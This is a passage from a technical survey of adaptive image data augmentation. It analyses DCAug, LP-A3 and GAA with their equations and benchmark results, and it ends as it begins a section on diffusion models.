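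At $\lambda = 0.5$, DCAug keeps the ruined version of the second photo, so the target model trains on an image labeled "cat" that no longer shows a cat. Both networks have high losses on this version, but the losses cancel and the reward is zero. The weak version's reward is slightly below zero because the teacher's loss on it is slightly higher than the student's.

How much protection the teacher gives depends on $\lambda$. Let $\Delta_s$ be the rise in the student's loss from the weak version to the strong one, and $\Delta_t$ the rise in the teacher's. If the student finds the strong version harder, DCAug keeps it when:

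$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,\Delta_s$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the teacher's loss may rise by up to four times as much as the student's, which lets through both ruined cats. At 0.5, it may rise by at most the same amount. At 0.8, it may rise by at most a quarter as much, which rules out both ruined cats but keeps the tilted one by only 0.02.

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the teacher's influence disappears and DCAug trains on whichever version is harder for the student. This is close to MaxUp, which Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi describe as making several random copies of an image and training on the one with the highest loss. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, DCAug picks whichever version is easier for the teacher, which is usually the weak one, so the strong transformations almost disappear from training.

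The second cat's problem is most likely to occur early in training, when the teacher may well do worse than the student on easy images. If the teacher starts as a copy of the student, its starting weights, including an untrained final layer, still make up 37% of its average after 1,000 steps, and runs on four of the datasets last only 5,000 steps.

A teacher that is too similar to the student causes a different problem. If the two networks give the same predictions, $\Delta_t$ equals $\Delta_s$ for every image. Any $\lambda$ above 0.5 then rejects every strong version that is harder than the weak one, and any $\lambda$ below 0.5 accepts them all. Either way, the reward can't distinguish an image with a tilted cat from one where the cat is missing.

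DCAug also assumes that the weak version keeps its class. It applies the strong transformation on top of the weak one, so if the weak crop removes the cat, neither version shows it, and the rule still selects one of them.

### Class labels or domain labels

The label version of DCAug uses the reward above. A second version instead takes one loss from a separate network that learns to identify an image's domain, such as "photograph" or "sketch", and the other from an EMA teacher of that network. The target model still trains on the chosen image with its class label, but the class doesn't directly affect which image is chosen.

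Suppose a strong transformation erases the cat from a sketch and leaves a few pencil lines on white paper. The domain teacher can still easily classify the image as a sketch, so its loss stays low and the image may pass. In the label version, the teacher's loss on "cat" would probably be high. The domain version also penalizes some changes that ought to be useful. For example, making a photograph look like a sketch raises the domain teacher's loss, although it would be good preparation for classifying sketches.

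Despite these differences, both versions averaged 65.2% on unseen domains and scored 86.1% on PACS. If DCAug's benefit came mainly from catching images that had lost their class, the version that checks the class should have scored higher.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tried combining the domain loss, for diversity, with the class loss, for consistency. Accuracy on PACS was 81.8%, and 80.1% when both losses came from EMA copies. Both results were below the 84.2% from weak augmentation alone, even though the combination should in theory suit the task best by favouring images with an unfamiliar style and a recognizable object. DDAIG, an earlier method with a similar combination, reached 83.1%.

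They attribute the failure to domains being much easier to recognize than classes. If a strong transformation raises the domain loss from 0.01 to 0.05 and the class loss from 0.2 to 1.0, the strong version loses at all three values of $\lambda$ in the table.

Excessive rejection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because rejecting every strong version would leave only weak augmentation, which did better. The mixed reward may also do harm because it never favours images whose class is hard to recognize. Other things being equal, it is higher for versions that the target model, or its average, already classifies well.

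### Results on unseen domains

The table shows accuracy on unseen domains, with standard deviations over three runs. TeachDCAug is the label version, but it uses the EMA teacher instead of the student as the final classifier. The figures for weak augmentation come from earlier publications.

| Dataset | Weak augmentation | TrivialAugment, standard | TrivialAugment, widened | DCAug, domain version | DCAug, label version | TeachDCAug |
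|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 ± 0.1 | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 0.8 | 86.1 ± 0.9 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 88.4 ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.3 ± 0.1 | 78.6 ± 0.5 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 78.9 ± 0.5 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.4 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 68.0 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 0.4 | 70.4 ± 0.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 ± 0.6 | 47.8 ± 1.6 | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 48.7 ± 0.8 | 49.3 ± 1.5 | 51.1 ± 1.1 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 ± 0.1 | 43.8 ± 0.2 | 43.7 ± 0.3 | 43.7 ± 0.3 | 43.8 ± 0.2 | 46.4 ± 0.1 |
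| Average | 64.2 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 67.0 |

Comparing DCAug with widened TrivialAugment isolates the effect of rejection, because both draw from the same transformations. DCAug's average gain is 0.2 points. If the runs vary independently, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show that rejection helps on unseen domains. On OfficeHome, both versions of DCAug scored slightly lower than random augmentation.

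The full point gained over weak augmentation is more convincing, but most of it comes from strong random augmentation. The gain also depends heavily on the domain. On PACS sketches, accuracy rose from 76.6% with weak augmentation to between 80.8% and 81.5% with DCAug, while on PACS photographs it fell from 97.4% to 96.3%. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points on clip art and fell by about one point on art.

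Photographs are a poor test of generalization here because the network has already trained on ImageNet. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method scored 95.0% on PACS photographs and ordinary training scored 95.1% when the whole network was fine-tuned, which the paper attributes to the photographs' resemblance to ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns more generally that the usual evaluation procedure may leak information about the test domain.

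The label version's advantage also depended on the network. With a vision transformer on PACS, weak augmentation scored 85.0%, TrivialAugment 83.8%, the domain version of DCAug 85.4%, and the label version 84.3%. Rejection may have undone some of the harm from strong augmentation, but all these differences are within the margin of error.

TeachDCAug's lead of almost two points seems to come mostly from averaging weights. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network on the same datasets without DCAug. Averaging its weights over nearly all of training raised accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5%. SWAD, another averaging method, reached 66.9%. TeachDCAug reached 67.0%, so its choice of images accounts for at most half a point. Applying an EMA to a network trained with widened TrivialAugment would settle this, but the DCAug experiments do not include that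 run.

DCAug needs less computation than a learned search, but it still slows training. On PACS, one training step took 0.13 seconds with weak augmentation, 0.21 with DCAug's label version and 0.25 with its domain version.

### Choosing the balancing coefficient

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and chose between them by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. They also plotted accuracy on unseen domains for each value. On PACS, 0.8 was best for all four domains, and on VLCS it was best or tied. These results favour consistency, since at 0.8 the teacher's loss may rise only a quarter as much as the student's. But on OfficeHome the best value was 0.8 for art, 0.5 for clip art and 0.2 for product pictures. On DomainNet, 0.2 was best for photographs and 0.8 for sketches.

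Some of this variation is probably noise. On PACS cartoons, a $\lambda$ of 0.8 beat 0.2 by about 2 points and 0.5 by about 5, and art showed a similar dip in the middle. If $\lambda$ only traded diversity for consistency, one wouldn't expect a middle value to do worse than both a lower and a higher one. These differences are also much larger than DCAug's half-point gain over random augmentation on PACS.

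Accuracy on the training domains is also an unreliable guide to the best $\lambda$. Arpit and colleagues measured accuracy on the training domains and on an unseen domain at intervals during training on TerraIncognita. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary networks, depending on which location was unseen, and between 0.52 and 0.90 with averaged weights. They also found a poor correlation across separately trained networks, which are what must be compared to choose $\lambda$.

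### Familiar domains

The evidence for rejection is stronger when the test images come from the same domains as the training images. Average accuracy over the five datasets was 84.4% with TrivialAugment's standard ranges, 84.0% with the widened ones and 84.5% with either version of DCAug. Most of the differences come from two datasets.

| Method | TerraIncognita, familiar domains | DomainNet, familiar domains |
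|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment, standard | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 62.7 ± 0.1 |
| TrivialAugment, widened | 89.7 ± 0.1 | 62.0 ± 0.1 |
| DCAug, domain version | 91.6 ± 0.2 | 62.8 ± 0.1 |
| DCAug, label version | 91.3 ± 0.2 | 62.8 ± 0.1 |

On TerraIncognita, DCAug beat widened TrivialAugment by 1.6 to 1.9 points, far more than the variation between runs. Animals in wildlife photographs are often small or near the edge, so a large shift can remove them. Random augmentation with the widened ranges lowers accuracy on familiar images and may not raise it on unfamiliar ones. DCAug can therefore use the same ranges without losing accuracy on familiar images.

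Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also measured diversity and consistency on PACS. They used the training loss to measure diversity and a version of Affinity with its sign reversed to measure consistency, so a smaller drop in accuracy on transformed images meant higher consistency. They measured consistency on held-out images from the training domains and again on the unseen domain. In both cases, widened TrivialAugment was the most diverse and weak augmentation was the most consistent, while the DCAug variants fell in between and had the highest accuracy.

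A method that mixes weak and strong versions of the same images will almost certainly land in an intermediate position, even if it chooses between them by coin toss. In the PACS results for art and photographs, DCAug used weak and strong versions about equally often, so a coin toss would be a natural control, but the paper's comparisons do not include one. This control would show whether the reward picks out the right images or training merely benefits from a milder mixture. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the label and domain variants of DCAug scored equally.

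DCAug used strong versions more often for cartoons and sketches. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues suggest that these pictures benefit more from augmentation because they differ more from ImageNet. However, each plot also gives the accuracy on its domain when that domain was unseen. If the plot labelled "sketch" describes a run that held sketches out, DCAug applied the strong transformations to photographs, art and cartoons instead.

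### Comparisons since DCAug

Later methods have outperformed TeachDCAug on the shared datasets, mostly by changing something other than the choice of transformations. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved ordinary training by adjusting its length for each dataset, averaging weights, retraining with the validation images included and starting from better initial weights. Those weights came from a network trained with AugMix, so strong augmentation still contributed. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) describes DCCL, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly across domains.

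| Method | VLCS | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging alone (Arpit and colleagues) | 78.2% | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| TeachDCAug | 78.8% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| ERM++ | 78.0% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| DCCL | 80.0% | 53.7% | 47.5% |

ERM++ averaged 68.9% across all five datasets, compared with 67.0% for TeachDCAug. Any of these methods could be combined with DCAug, and Teterwak and colleagues suggest adding stronger augmentation to ERM++ as future work.

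Small differences between separately published results mean little, because even the same baseline's score varies between papers. Ordinary training on DomainNet scores 44.0% in the DCAug comparison but 41.6% in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). CORAL, a method that matches the statistics of a network's internal signals across domains, scores 47.6% on TerraIncognita in the DCAug comparison but 41.6% in a rerun for *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026). Both gaps are many times larger than DCAug's average gain from rejection.

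Other recent work on strong augmentation has focused on preserving what the network has already learned. *PEER Pressure* (2025) pairs random augmentation with a model whose weights are averaged during training, to reduce swings in accuracy on unseen domains. In *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), DCAug's lead author Aminbeidokhti, with Medeiros and colleagues, repeatedly reset a random share of the network's weights to their pretrained values during training and found that high reset rates worked best.

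Rejection may also become unnecessary when the pool of transformations is varied enough. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) reports tests on real street photographs of networks trained on driving-game scenes redrawn in many artistic styles. When the pool of styles was large, there was no need to filter out those with complex textures, which might obscure the objects. The filter removed whole styles rather than individual images, so it is only roughly comparable to DCAug's rule.

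## Moving an image as far as possible under a label constraint

DCAug can only choose between two versions of an image, both made with a fixed list of operations. LP-A3 (Label-Preserving Adversarial Auto-Augment) needs no such list. Yang, Sun and colleagues designed it in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (2022) for subjects such as medical scans, where it may be unclear which operations are safe. It changes the pixels directly, moving the image as far as it can from the original while keeping the target model's probability for the label almost the same. LP-A3 treats the label as a constraint, whereas DCAug's reward lets a gain in hardness make up for a loss of consistency.

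### Label information and nuisance

The method starts from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about an image's class $Y$, before anyone has seen the image, is the entropy $H(Y)$. With ten equally common classes it is $\log 10$, about 2.30. If $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing image $X$, then the mutual information between image and class is:

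$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

A clear photograph leaves no uncertainty about the class, so it carries 2.30 nats of information, while a blank frame carries none. A blurred picture that could equally be a cat or a dog leaves 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so it carries 1.61.

The nuisance $N$ is everything else in the image, such as which way the cat faces or how bright the room is. Formally, $N$ is statistically independent of the class, and the two together determine every pixel. An ideal copy $X'$ keeps all the information about the class and as little as possible about the original's nuisance. Yang and colleagues prove that the best internal representation learned from such copies keeps everything relevant to the class and almost nothing else, provided the representation doesn't depend on which alteration produced each copy.

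This definition of nuisance depends on the dataset. If every deer photograph showed woodland and no other photograph did, woodland would predict the class, so it could not be part of the nuisance. A copy showing the woodland without the deer would then keep all the label information.

Preserving mutual information with the label also doesn't guarantee that a copy looks like its class. Suppose a transformation turns every handwritten 6 into a 9 and every 9 into a 6. No label information is lost, because anyone who knows about the swap can recover the original label, but that label is now wrong for every copy.

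### Why the cross term vanishes

Nobody can observe the nuisance separately, so LP-A3 needs an objective that leaves it out. It minimizes the information that the copy shares with the whole original:

$$\min_{X'} I(X';X) \quad \text{with} \quad I(X';Y) = I(X;Y)$$

To see why this is equivalent, replace $X$ with the pair $(Y,N)$. The pair determines the original, and the copy depends on the pair only through the original, so $I(X';X) = I(X';Y,N)$. The chain rule for mutual information then gives:

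$$I(X';X) = I(X';Y) + I(X';N) + I(Y;N|X') - I(Y;N)$$

The last term is zero because class and nuisance are independent. The cross term, $I(Y;N|X')$, measures how much class and nuisance reveal about each other once the copy is known. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the copy:

$$0 \le I(Y;N|X') \le H(Y|X')$$

The derivation assumes that the original image fully determines its label, so $H(Y|X) = 0$. The constraint preserves all the label information, so $H(Y|X') = 0$ too, and the cross term vanishes. This leaves $I(X';N)$ plus the constant $I(X';Y)$. Minimizing the information $X'$ shares with the original image therefore minimizes the information it shares with the nuisance $N$.

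The cross term can be large if the copy doesn't determine the label. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and half of each were taken by day and half by night. Each copy is a single mark, black for "cat by day or dog by night" and white for the other two combinations. The mark alone gives no information about either the animal or the time of day. It still shares 0.69 units of information with the original, all of it in the cross term, because the mark and the time of day together determine the animal.

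Real datasets contain ambiguous photographs, such as the one of an academic gown worn with a mortarboard. Yang and colleagues suggest a tie-breaking rule that gives each image one label. The derivation still holds if the rule depends only on the image, but dataset labels don't follow such a rule. The resulting cross term is no larger than the average remaining uncertainty about the label, for example at most 0.1 if that uncertainty is 0.1.

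### From information to gradient steps

Mutual information between images is too hard to compute, so LP-A3 replaces both parts of the objective with quantities computed from the target model. For the constraint, it uses the model's average cross-entropy loss to estimate the uncertainty about the label. Keeping the label information then means keeping the loss the same. This also rules out the swapped 6s and 9s, at least if the model can tell them apart, because the loss is measured against the original label. But the average loss equals the true uncertainty only if the model's probabilities are correct, and is higher otherwise.

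For the objective, LP-A3 uses a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce inside a network. Let $\hat F_l(x)$ be the normalized responses of layer $l$, whose maps are $w_l$ wide and $h_l$ high. The method scales the responses of all $L$ layers by the size of their maps and joins them into one long list:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat F_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat F_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

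Yang and colleagues chose this distance because earlier studies had found that it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. However, LP-A3 computes it with the target model's own layers, which change throughout training and may start from random weights. A large distance also doesn't mean that two images share little information. Inverting an image's colours can move it a long way in a network's internal representation, but a second inversion restores the original exactly.

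Requiring exactly the same loss would make the search impractical, so LP-A3 allows a margin $\sigma$:

$$\log p(y|x') \ge \log p(y|x) - \sigma$$

It then turns the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier $\mu$, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation:

$$\min_{x'} \; -d(x,x') + \mu \max\big(0,\; \log p(y|x) - \log p(y|x') - \sigma\big)$$

Suppose the original cat has a probability of 0.90 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. A copy at 0.85 has lost 0.057 in log-probability, which is within the margin, so it incurs no penalty. A copy at 0.60 has lost 0.405, which exceeds the margin by 0.305. With $\mu = 10$, its penalty is 3.05, so it would be worth choosing over the first copy only if it were at least 3.05 units further from the original.

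The search starts from the original plus a little noise and takes five gradient steps on the pixels while the target model's weights stay fixed. The multiplier rises to 10 over these steps, so distance matters most at first and the label matters more later. The model then trains on both the original images and the altered copies. The procedure doesn't check whether the final copies satisfy the constraint, so some may fall outside the margin.

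LP-A3 tracks how much the model's prediction for each image changes during training and makes copies only of the images with the least stable predictions. Yang and colleagues argue that the model generalizes badly near these images. A copy of an image with a stable prediction could also end up very far from the original and bias the training.

### What the margin certifies

The constraint limits the relative fall in probability, because $p(y|x')$ must be at least $e^{-\sigma}p(y|x)$. The experiments used margins of 0.002 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and the medical images. The table also includes a looser margin of 0.1.

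| Probability of the label on the original | Minimum on the copy, $\sigma = 0.002$ | $\sigma = 0.02$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.898 | 0.882 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.588 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.294 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.0998 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

The model still classifies a copy with a cat probability of 0.81 as a cat. But a copy at 0.27 may satisfy the constraint even though the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. In the last row, a blank frame would pass if the model gave each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. At the start of training, the model gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the constraint permits almost any change.

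A smaller margin doesn't help with such images, because it keeps the copy's prediction closer to one that was already poor. Requiring a minimum probability, such as 0.8, would exclude them. The selection rule may make them more common, since images with unstable predictions are probably often ones that the model doesn't yet recognize with confidence.

The margin also means that LP-A3 barely increases hardness, the target model's loss on the altered image. With $\sigma = 0.02$, an original with a loss of 0.105 can produce copies with a loss of at most 0.125. Adversarial AutoAugment would give such copies a low reward. Yang and colleagues call them "hard positives" because they are far from the original in the model's internal representation. Any benefit must come from teaching the model to give the same answer over a wider region, not from correcting large mistakes.

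### Few labels and wrong labels

The largest gains came on tasks with few reliable labels. One such task is semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no label. Yang and colleagues added LP-A3 to FixMatch, which predicts a class from a mildly altered image and, if the prediction is confident, uses that class as the label for a strongly altered version of the same image. The table shows accuracy with standard deviations over three runs.

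| Dataset | Labelled images | FixMatch | FixMatch with LP-A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 89.51 ± 3.14% | 92.39 ± 1.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 93.81 ± 0.29% | 94.03 ± 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 94.66 ± 0.13% | 95.11 ± 0.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 49.30 ± 2.45% | 56.16 ± 1.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 67.21 ± 0.94% | 72.23 ± 0.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 74.31 ± 0.35% | 77.11 ± 0.16% |

The CIFAR-100 gains are much larger than the variation between runs. With four labels per class, the improvement of almost 7 points is about four times its standard error. On CIFAR-10 with 40 or 250 labels, the difference could be due to chance.

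Part of the benefit is faster learning. On ImageNet with labels for 10% of the images, LP-A3 was ahead by 6.8 points after 100,000 training steps but by only 0.8 after 400,000. The CIFAR runs stopped after about 262,000 steps, so their gains might also shrink with longer training. The additional computation doesn't fully explain the gains, because LP-A3 still beat FixMatch in the same training time when the researchers reused each copy for 10 or 100 epochs.

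They also tested CIFAR images with randomly corrupted labels, adding LP-A3 to two methods designed for such data, DivideMix and PES.

| Dataset and share of corrupted labels | DivideMix | with LP-A3 | PES | with LP-A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 94.4% | 94.89 ± 0.05% | 94.89 ± 0.12% | 95.10 ± 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 75.4% | 79.35 ± 1.33% | 84.98 ± 0.36% | 87.71 ± 0.36% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 74.2% | 74.12 ± 0.23% | 74.19 ± 0.23% | 74.57 ± 0.25% |
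| CIFAR-100, 80% | 59.6% | 61.00 ± 0.34% | 61.47 ± 0.38% | 62.98 ± 0.49% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 31.0% | 32.55 ± 0.25% | 21.15 ± 3.15% | 40.61 ± 1.10% |

The most striking result in the paper is the jump from 21.15% to 40.61% when LP-A3 is added to PES, but the PES baseline had largely failed. At the same noise level, LP-A3 improved DivideMix by only about 1.6 points. LP-A3 probably kept PES from collapsing, which is useful but not typical of its gains elsewhere.

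In both kinds of experiment, LP-A3 often preserved a label that the network had predicted. For unlabelled images it used FixMatch's prediction, and for images with unreliable labels it used one supplied by DivideMix or PES. If the network misclassified a cat as a dog, the constraint preserved the "dog" prediction. The accuracy gains suggest that the benefit of the copies outweighed the harm from preserving wrong labels.

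With correct labels for all of CIFAR-10, the gains were tiny. Adding LP-A3 to Adversarial AutoAugment raised accuracy from 97.09% to 97.20% after 150 epochs, and these figures have no error bars.

### Medical images

Yang and colleagues compared LP-A3 with RandAugment on eight datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18, again over three runs.

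| Dataset | No added augmentation | RandAugment | LP-A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 94.34 ± 0.18% | 93.52 ± 0.09% | 94.42 ± 0.24% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 76.14 ± 0.09% | 73.71 ± 0.33% | 76.22 ± 0.27% |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 68.28 ± 0.17% | 62.03 ± 0.14% | 68.63 ± 0.14% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 96.81 ± 0.19% | 95.00 ± 0.21% | 96.97 ± 0.06% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 78.67 ± 0.26% | 76.00 ± 0.24% | 80.27 ± 0.54% |
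| OrganAMNIST (abdominal scans) | 94.21 ± 0.09% | 94.18 ± 0.20% | 94.73 ± 0.21% |
| OrganCMNIST (abdominal scans) | 91.81 ± 0.12% | 91.38 ± 0.14% | 92.41 ± 0.22% |
| OrganSMNIST (abdominal scans) | 81.57 ± 0.07% | 80.52 ± 0.32% | 82.28 ± 0.38% |

RandAugment lowered accuracy on every dataset, by 1.9 points on average. LP-A3 raised it by 0.5 points on average, but its gains on the bowel, skin and blood images were within the margin of error. Results with a ResNet-50 were similar, except that RandAugment slightly raised accuracy on OrganAMNIST.

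The harm on skin lesions is larger than it looks, because always guessing DermaMNIST's most common class already gives 67% accuracy (*Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, 2026). Without RandAugment, the ResNet-18 scored about 9 points above that, and RandAugment removed more than a quarter of this advantage. That paper used only mirror images and rotations of up to 15° for skin lesions, because colour is a diagnostic criterion. RandAugment's colour changes may have removed this cue, although the paper also notes that varying the colours can help networks recognize melanoma.

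The comparison somewhat favors LP-A3. The researchers tried three values for the share of images LP-A3 alters on each medical dataset, but took RandAugment's two settings from work on ordinary photographs. RandAugment might have done much less harm with a lower magnitude or fewer operations.

Augmentations designed with knowledge of the subject may also work better than methods that don't use it. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) describes augmentations that imitate the defects found in each kind of medical image. They made a ResNet-18 more robust to corrupted images than standard augmentation methods did, even when the defects tested were left out of training.

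Yang and colleagues also used heatmaps to show which parts of a skin image most influenced a classifier. The highlighted areas stayed much the same in LP-A3's copies, whereas RandAugment often recoloured or covered them. This is weak evidence that the copies still show the same diagnosis, because LP-A3 makes them so that a classifier keeps its prediction. A dermatologist could check the diagnosis independently.

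### Widening the margin

As the margin $\sigma$ increased, accuracy rose and then fell on all three kinds of task, but it stayed above the baseline at every value tested. A very small margin leaves the search little room to move away from the original image, while a large one may let more copies lose their class.

The fall could be due to lost labels or to excessive hardness. A wider margin permits a higher loss, and Li and Spratling found that too much hardness lowers accuracy in small networks. Showing people copies made with different margins would help separate the two explanations, but the experiments measured only the classifier's final accuracy.

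Altering every image was also not the best choice. Adding altered copies of only the 30% of images with the least stable predictions still beat the baselines. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that copies of the other images add little, but it doesn't show whether those copies were just unhelpful or had the wrong labels.

### Raising the loss and limiting the distance

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) presents GAA, which reverses the roles of loss and distance in LP-A3. GAA raises a model's loss and penalizes distance from the original image. It also has a different aim, which is to make "unlearnable" datasets usable again. People who don't want others to train networks on their pictures can make a dataset unlearnable by adding faint noise that predicts the class. A network then learns the noise and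 fails on images without it.

GAA first trains a ResNet-18 on the protected images until it depends on the noise, then freezes it. It searches for transformations $T$ that minimize:

$$-L(f(T(x)),y) + \lambda_1 \lVert \psi(T(x)) - \psi(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert T(x)-x \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a high loss, a sign that the transformation has destroyed the noise. The second penalizes changes in the internal responses $\psi$ of VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and the third penalizes changes to the pixels. Both penalties have a weight of 0.1. The search space contains AutoAugment's 16 operations plus blur and, for one kind of noise, conversion to grey. During the search, GAA blends the outputs of all the operations so that it can adjust their weights using gradients. During training, it draws single operations according to those weights.

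LP-A3 preserves the model's current prediction, so it depends on the model having learned the right features. Relying on this would be a serious mistake on a protected dataset, because the noise alone could keep the probability of "cat" close to 1 however much LP-A3 altered the cat. GAA lets the prediction change and penalizes changes in the image's appearance instead. But a small change in appearance can alter the class, as when changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A large enough rise in loss can also outweigh the penalties, so they don't strictly limit how far the image can change.

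The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on unprotected CIFAR-10 test images after training on images with different kinds of protective noise. GAA learned its policy from EMIN noise and used that policy for every row. The random method drew from the same kind of search space. UEraser, an older method, draws from three strong transformations and, early in training, uses the copy with the highest loss.

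| Noise in the training images | GAA | Random | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.57% | 94.78% | 91.93% |
| EMIN | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| AR | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| SEP | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| DC | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

GAA beat random choice on the noise it was trained for, but did much worse on three other kinds. UEraser beat GAA on all of them, and also on a sixth kind, TAP. The paper gives GAA and random choice exactly the same figures for TAP as for EMIN, possibly by mistake. Even on EMIN, GAA's lead over random choice disappeared when a ResNet-50 or the smaller MobileNetV2 was trained on the images. None of the results has error bars.

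When Dang and colleagues trained a new policy on NTGA, GAA's accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, ahead of random choice but behind UEraser's 90.21%. They attribute the earlier failure to the mismatch between the two kinds of noise. The new policy could also convert images to grey, which the old one couldn't, so matching the noise may not explain the whole improvement.

In the first row, GAA has the highest accuracy of the three on images without protective noise, which is some evidence that its transformations leave the content of images intact. But a milder policy would have the same effect. The experiments don't include a run without the two distance penalties, so they don't show whether the penalties are responsible.

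### When the model judges its own constraint

LP-A3's label constraint uses the target model's probabilities, and searching for the most distant image that satisfies it will tend to find images where those probabilities are wrong. If they were the true probabilities, the constraint would protect labels well. With $\sigma = 0.02$, an image that was certainly a cat would have to remain a cat with a probability of at least 98%. Dong and colleagues show that altered images add no label noise if the alteration leaves the true label probabilities unchanged.

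Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took such a search to extremes by moving images at least a set pixel distance from the original while minimizing the model's loss on the original label. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still classified every image correctly, with a confidence of almost 1, at a distance of 16. At that distance, each colour value typically changed by about 29% of its full range, and many of the objects had become coloured noise. Every image with that confidence would satisfy LP-A3's constraint, even at a margin of 0.002.

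A different network, VGG-11, recognized only 48.5% of the same images. A small test with five people also found a large gap between human and model accuracy. But VGG-11 did even worse on images with random noise of the same size, recognizing about 15%. Keeping the first model's answer therefore preserved some of the information VGG-11 uses, but far from all of it.

LP-A3 is less extreme because it takes five steps where Borji took 60, and it never forces a minimum distance. Its model also keeps training, so an image that fools one version of the model may not fool the next. If the model already gives a ruined copy's label a probability of 0.99, training on that copy does little immediate harm because the loss is close to zero. But the copy also does nothing to correct the model, and its low loss makes it harder to spot than a blank frame with a high loss.

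The measure of distance affects which images such a search finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* uses a similar search that can measure distance in pixels or in a chosen layer of the network. Distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while distance in later layers changed texture and pose. Using later layers made the images easier for people and other networks to recognize when the search was run on an ordinary network, but harder when it was run on one trained against pixel attacks. LP-A3 adds up distances from all layers, so its copies could include both kinds of change. Giving more weight to later layers might make LP-A3 safer for ordinary networks, but the result may not carry over, because that paper's search drew its images from a generator trained on natural pictures, while LP-A3 can produce any pattern of pixels.

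An image could also satisfy the constraint after its digit has changed if the model ignores the digit's strokes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on the number of bright pixels, which predicts 8s in MNIST fairly well.

Automatic methods are also unreliable at assigning a new label once an image's class has changed. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) examined an earlier algorithm that changes an image's class for people but not for the model. The algorithm didn't determine the new labels correctly, so the researchers used labels from people. With those labels, a network could learn to resist both these changes and ordinary adversarial attacks, as long as it trained on both at the same time.

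## Generating hard variants with diffusion models

LP-A3 can produce any pattern of pixels, so its search may end in patterns that no camera would record. A diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures, keeps the search among images that look like photographs. It can also make changes that lists of image operations don't include, such as moving a cat from a sofa to a snowy street. But a realistic picture can still show the wrong class. The search might turn the cat into a convincing dog, whereas a search over rotations and shifts might lose the class by pushing the cat out of the frame.

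### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged images. During training, the program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, each pixel of the mixture is half its original value plus 0.87 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it. Rearranging the formula turns that estimate, $\hat\epsilon$, into a guess at the clean picture:

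$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

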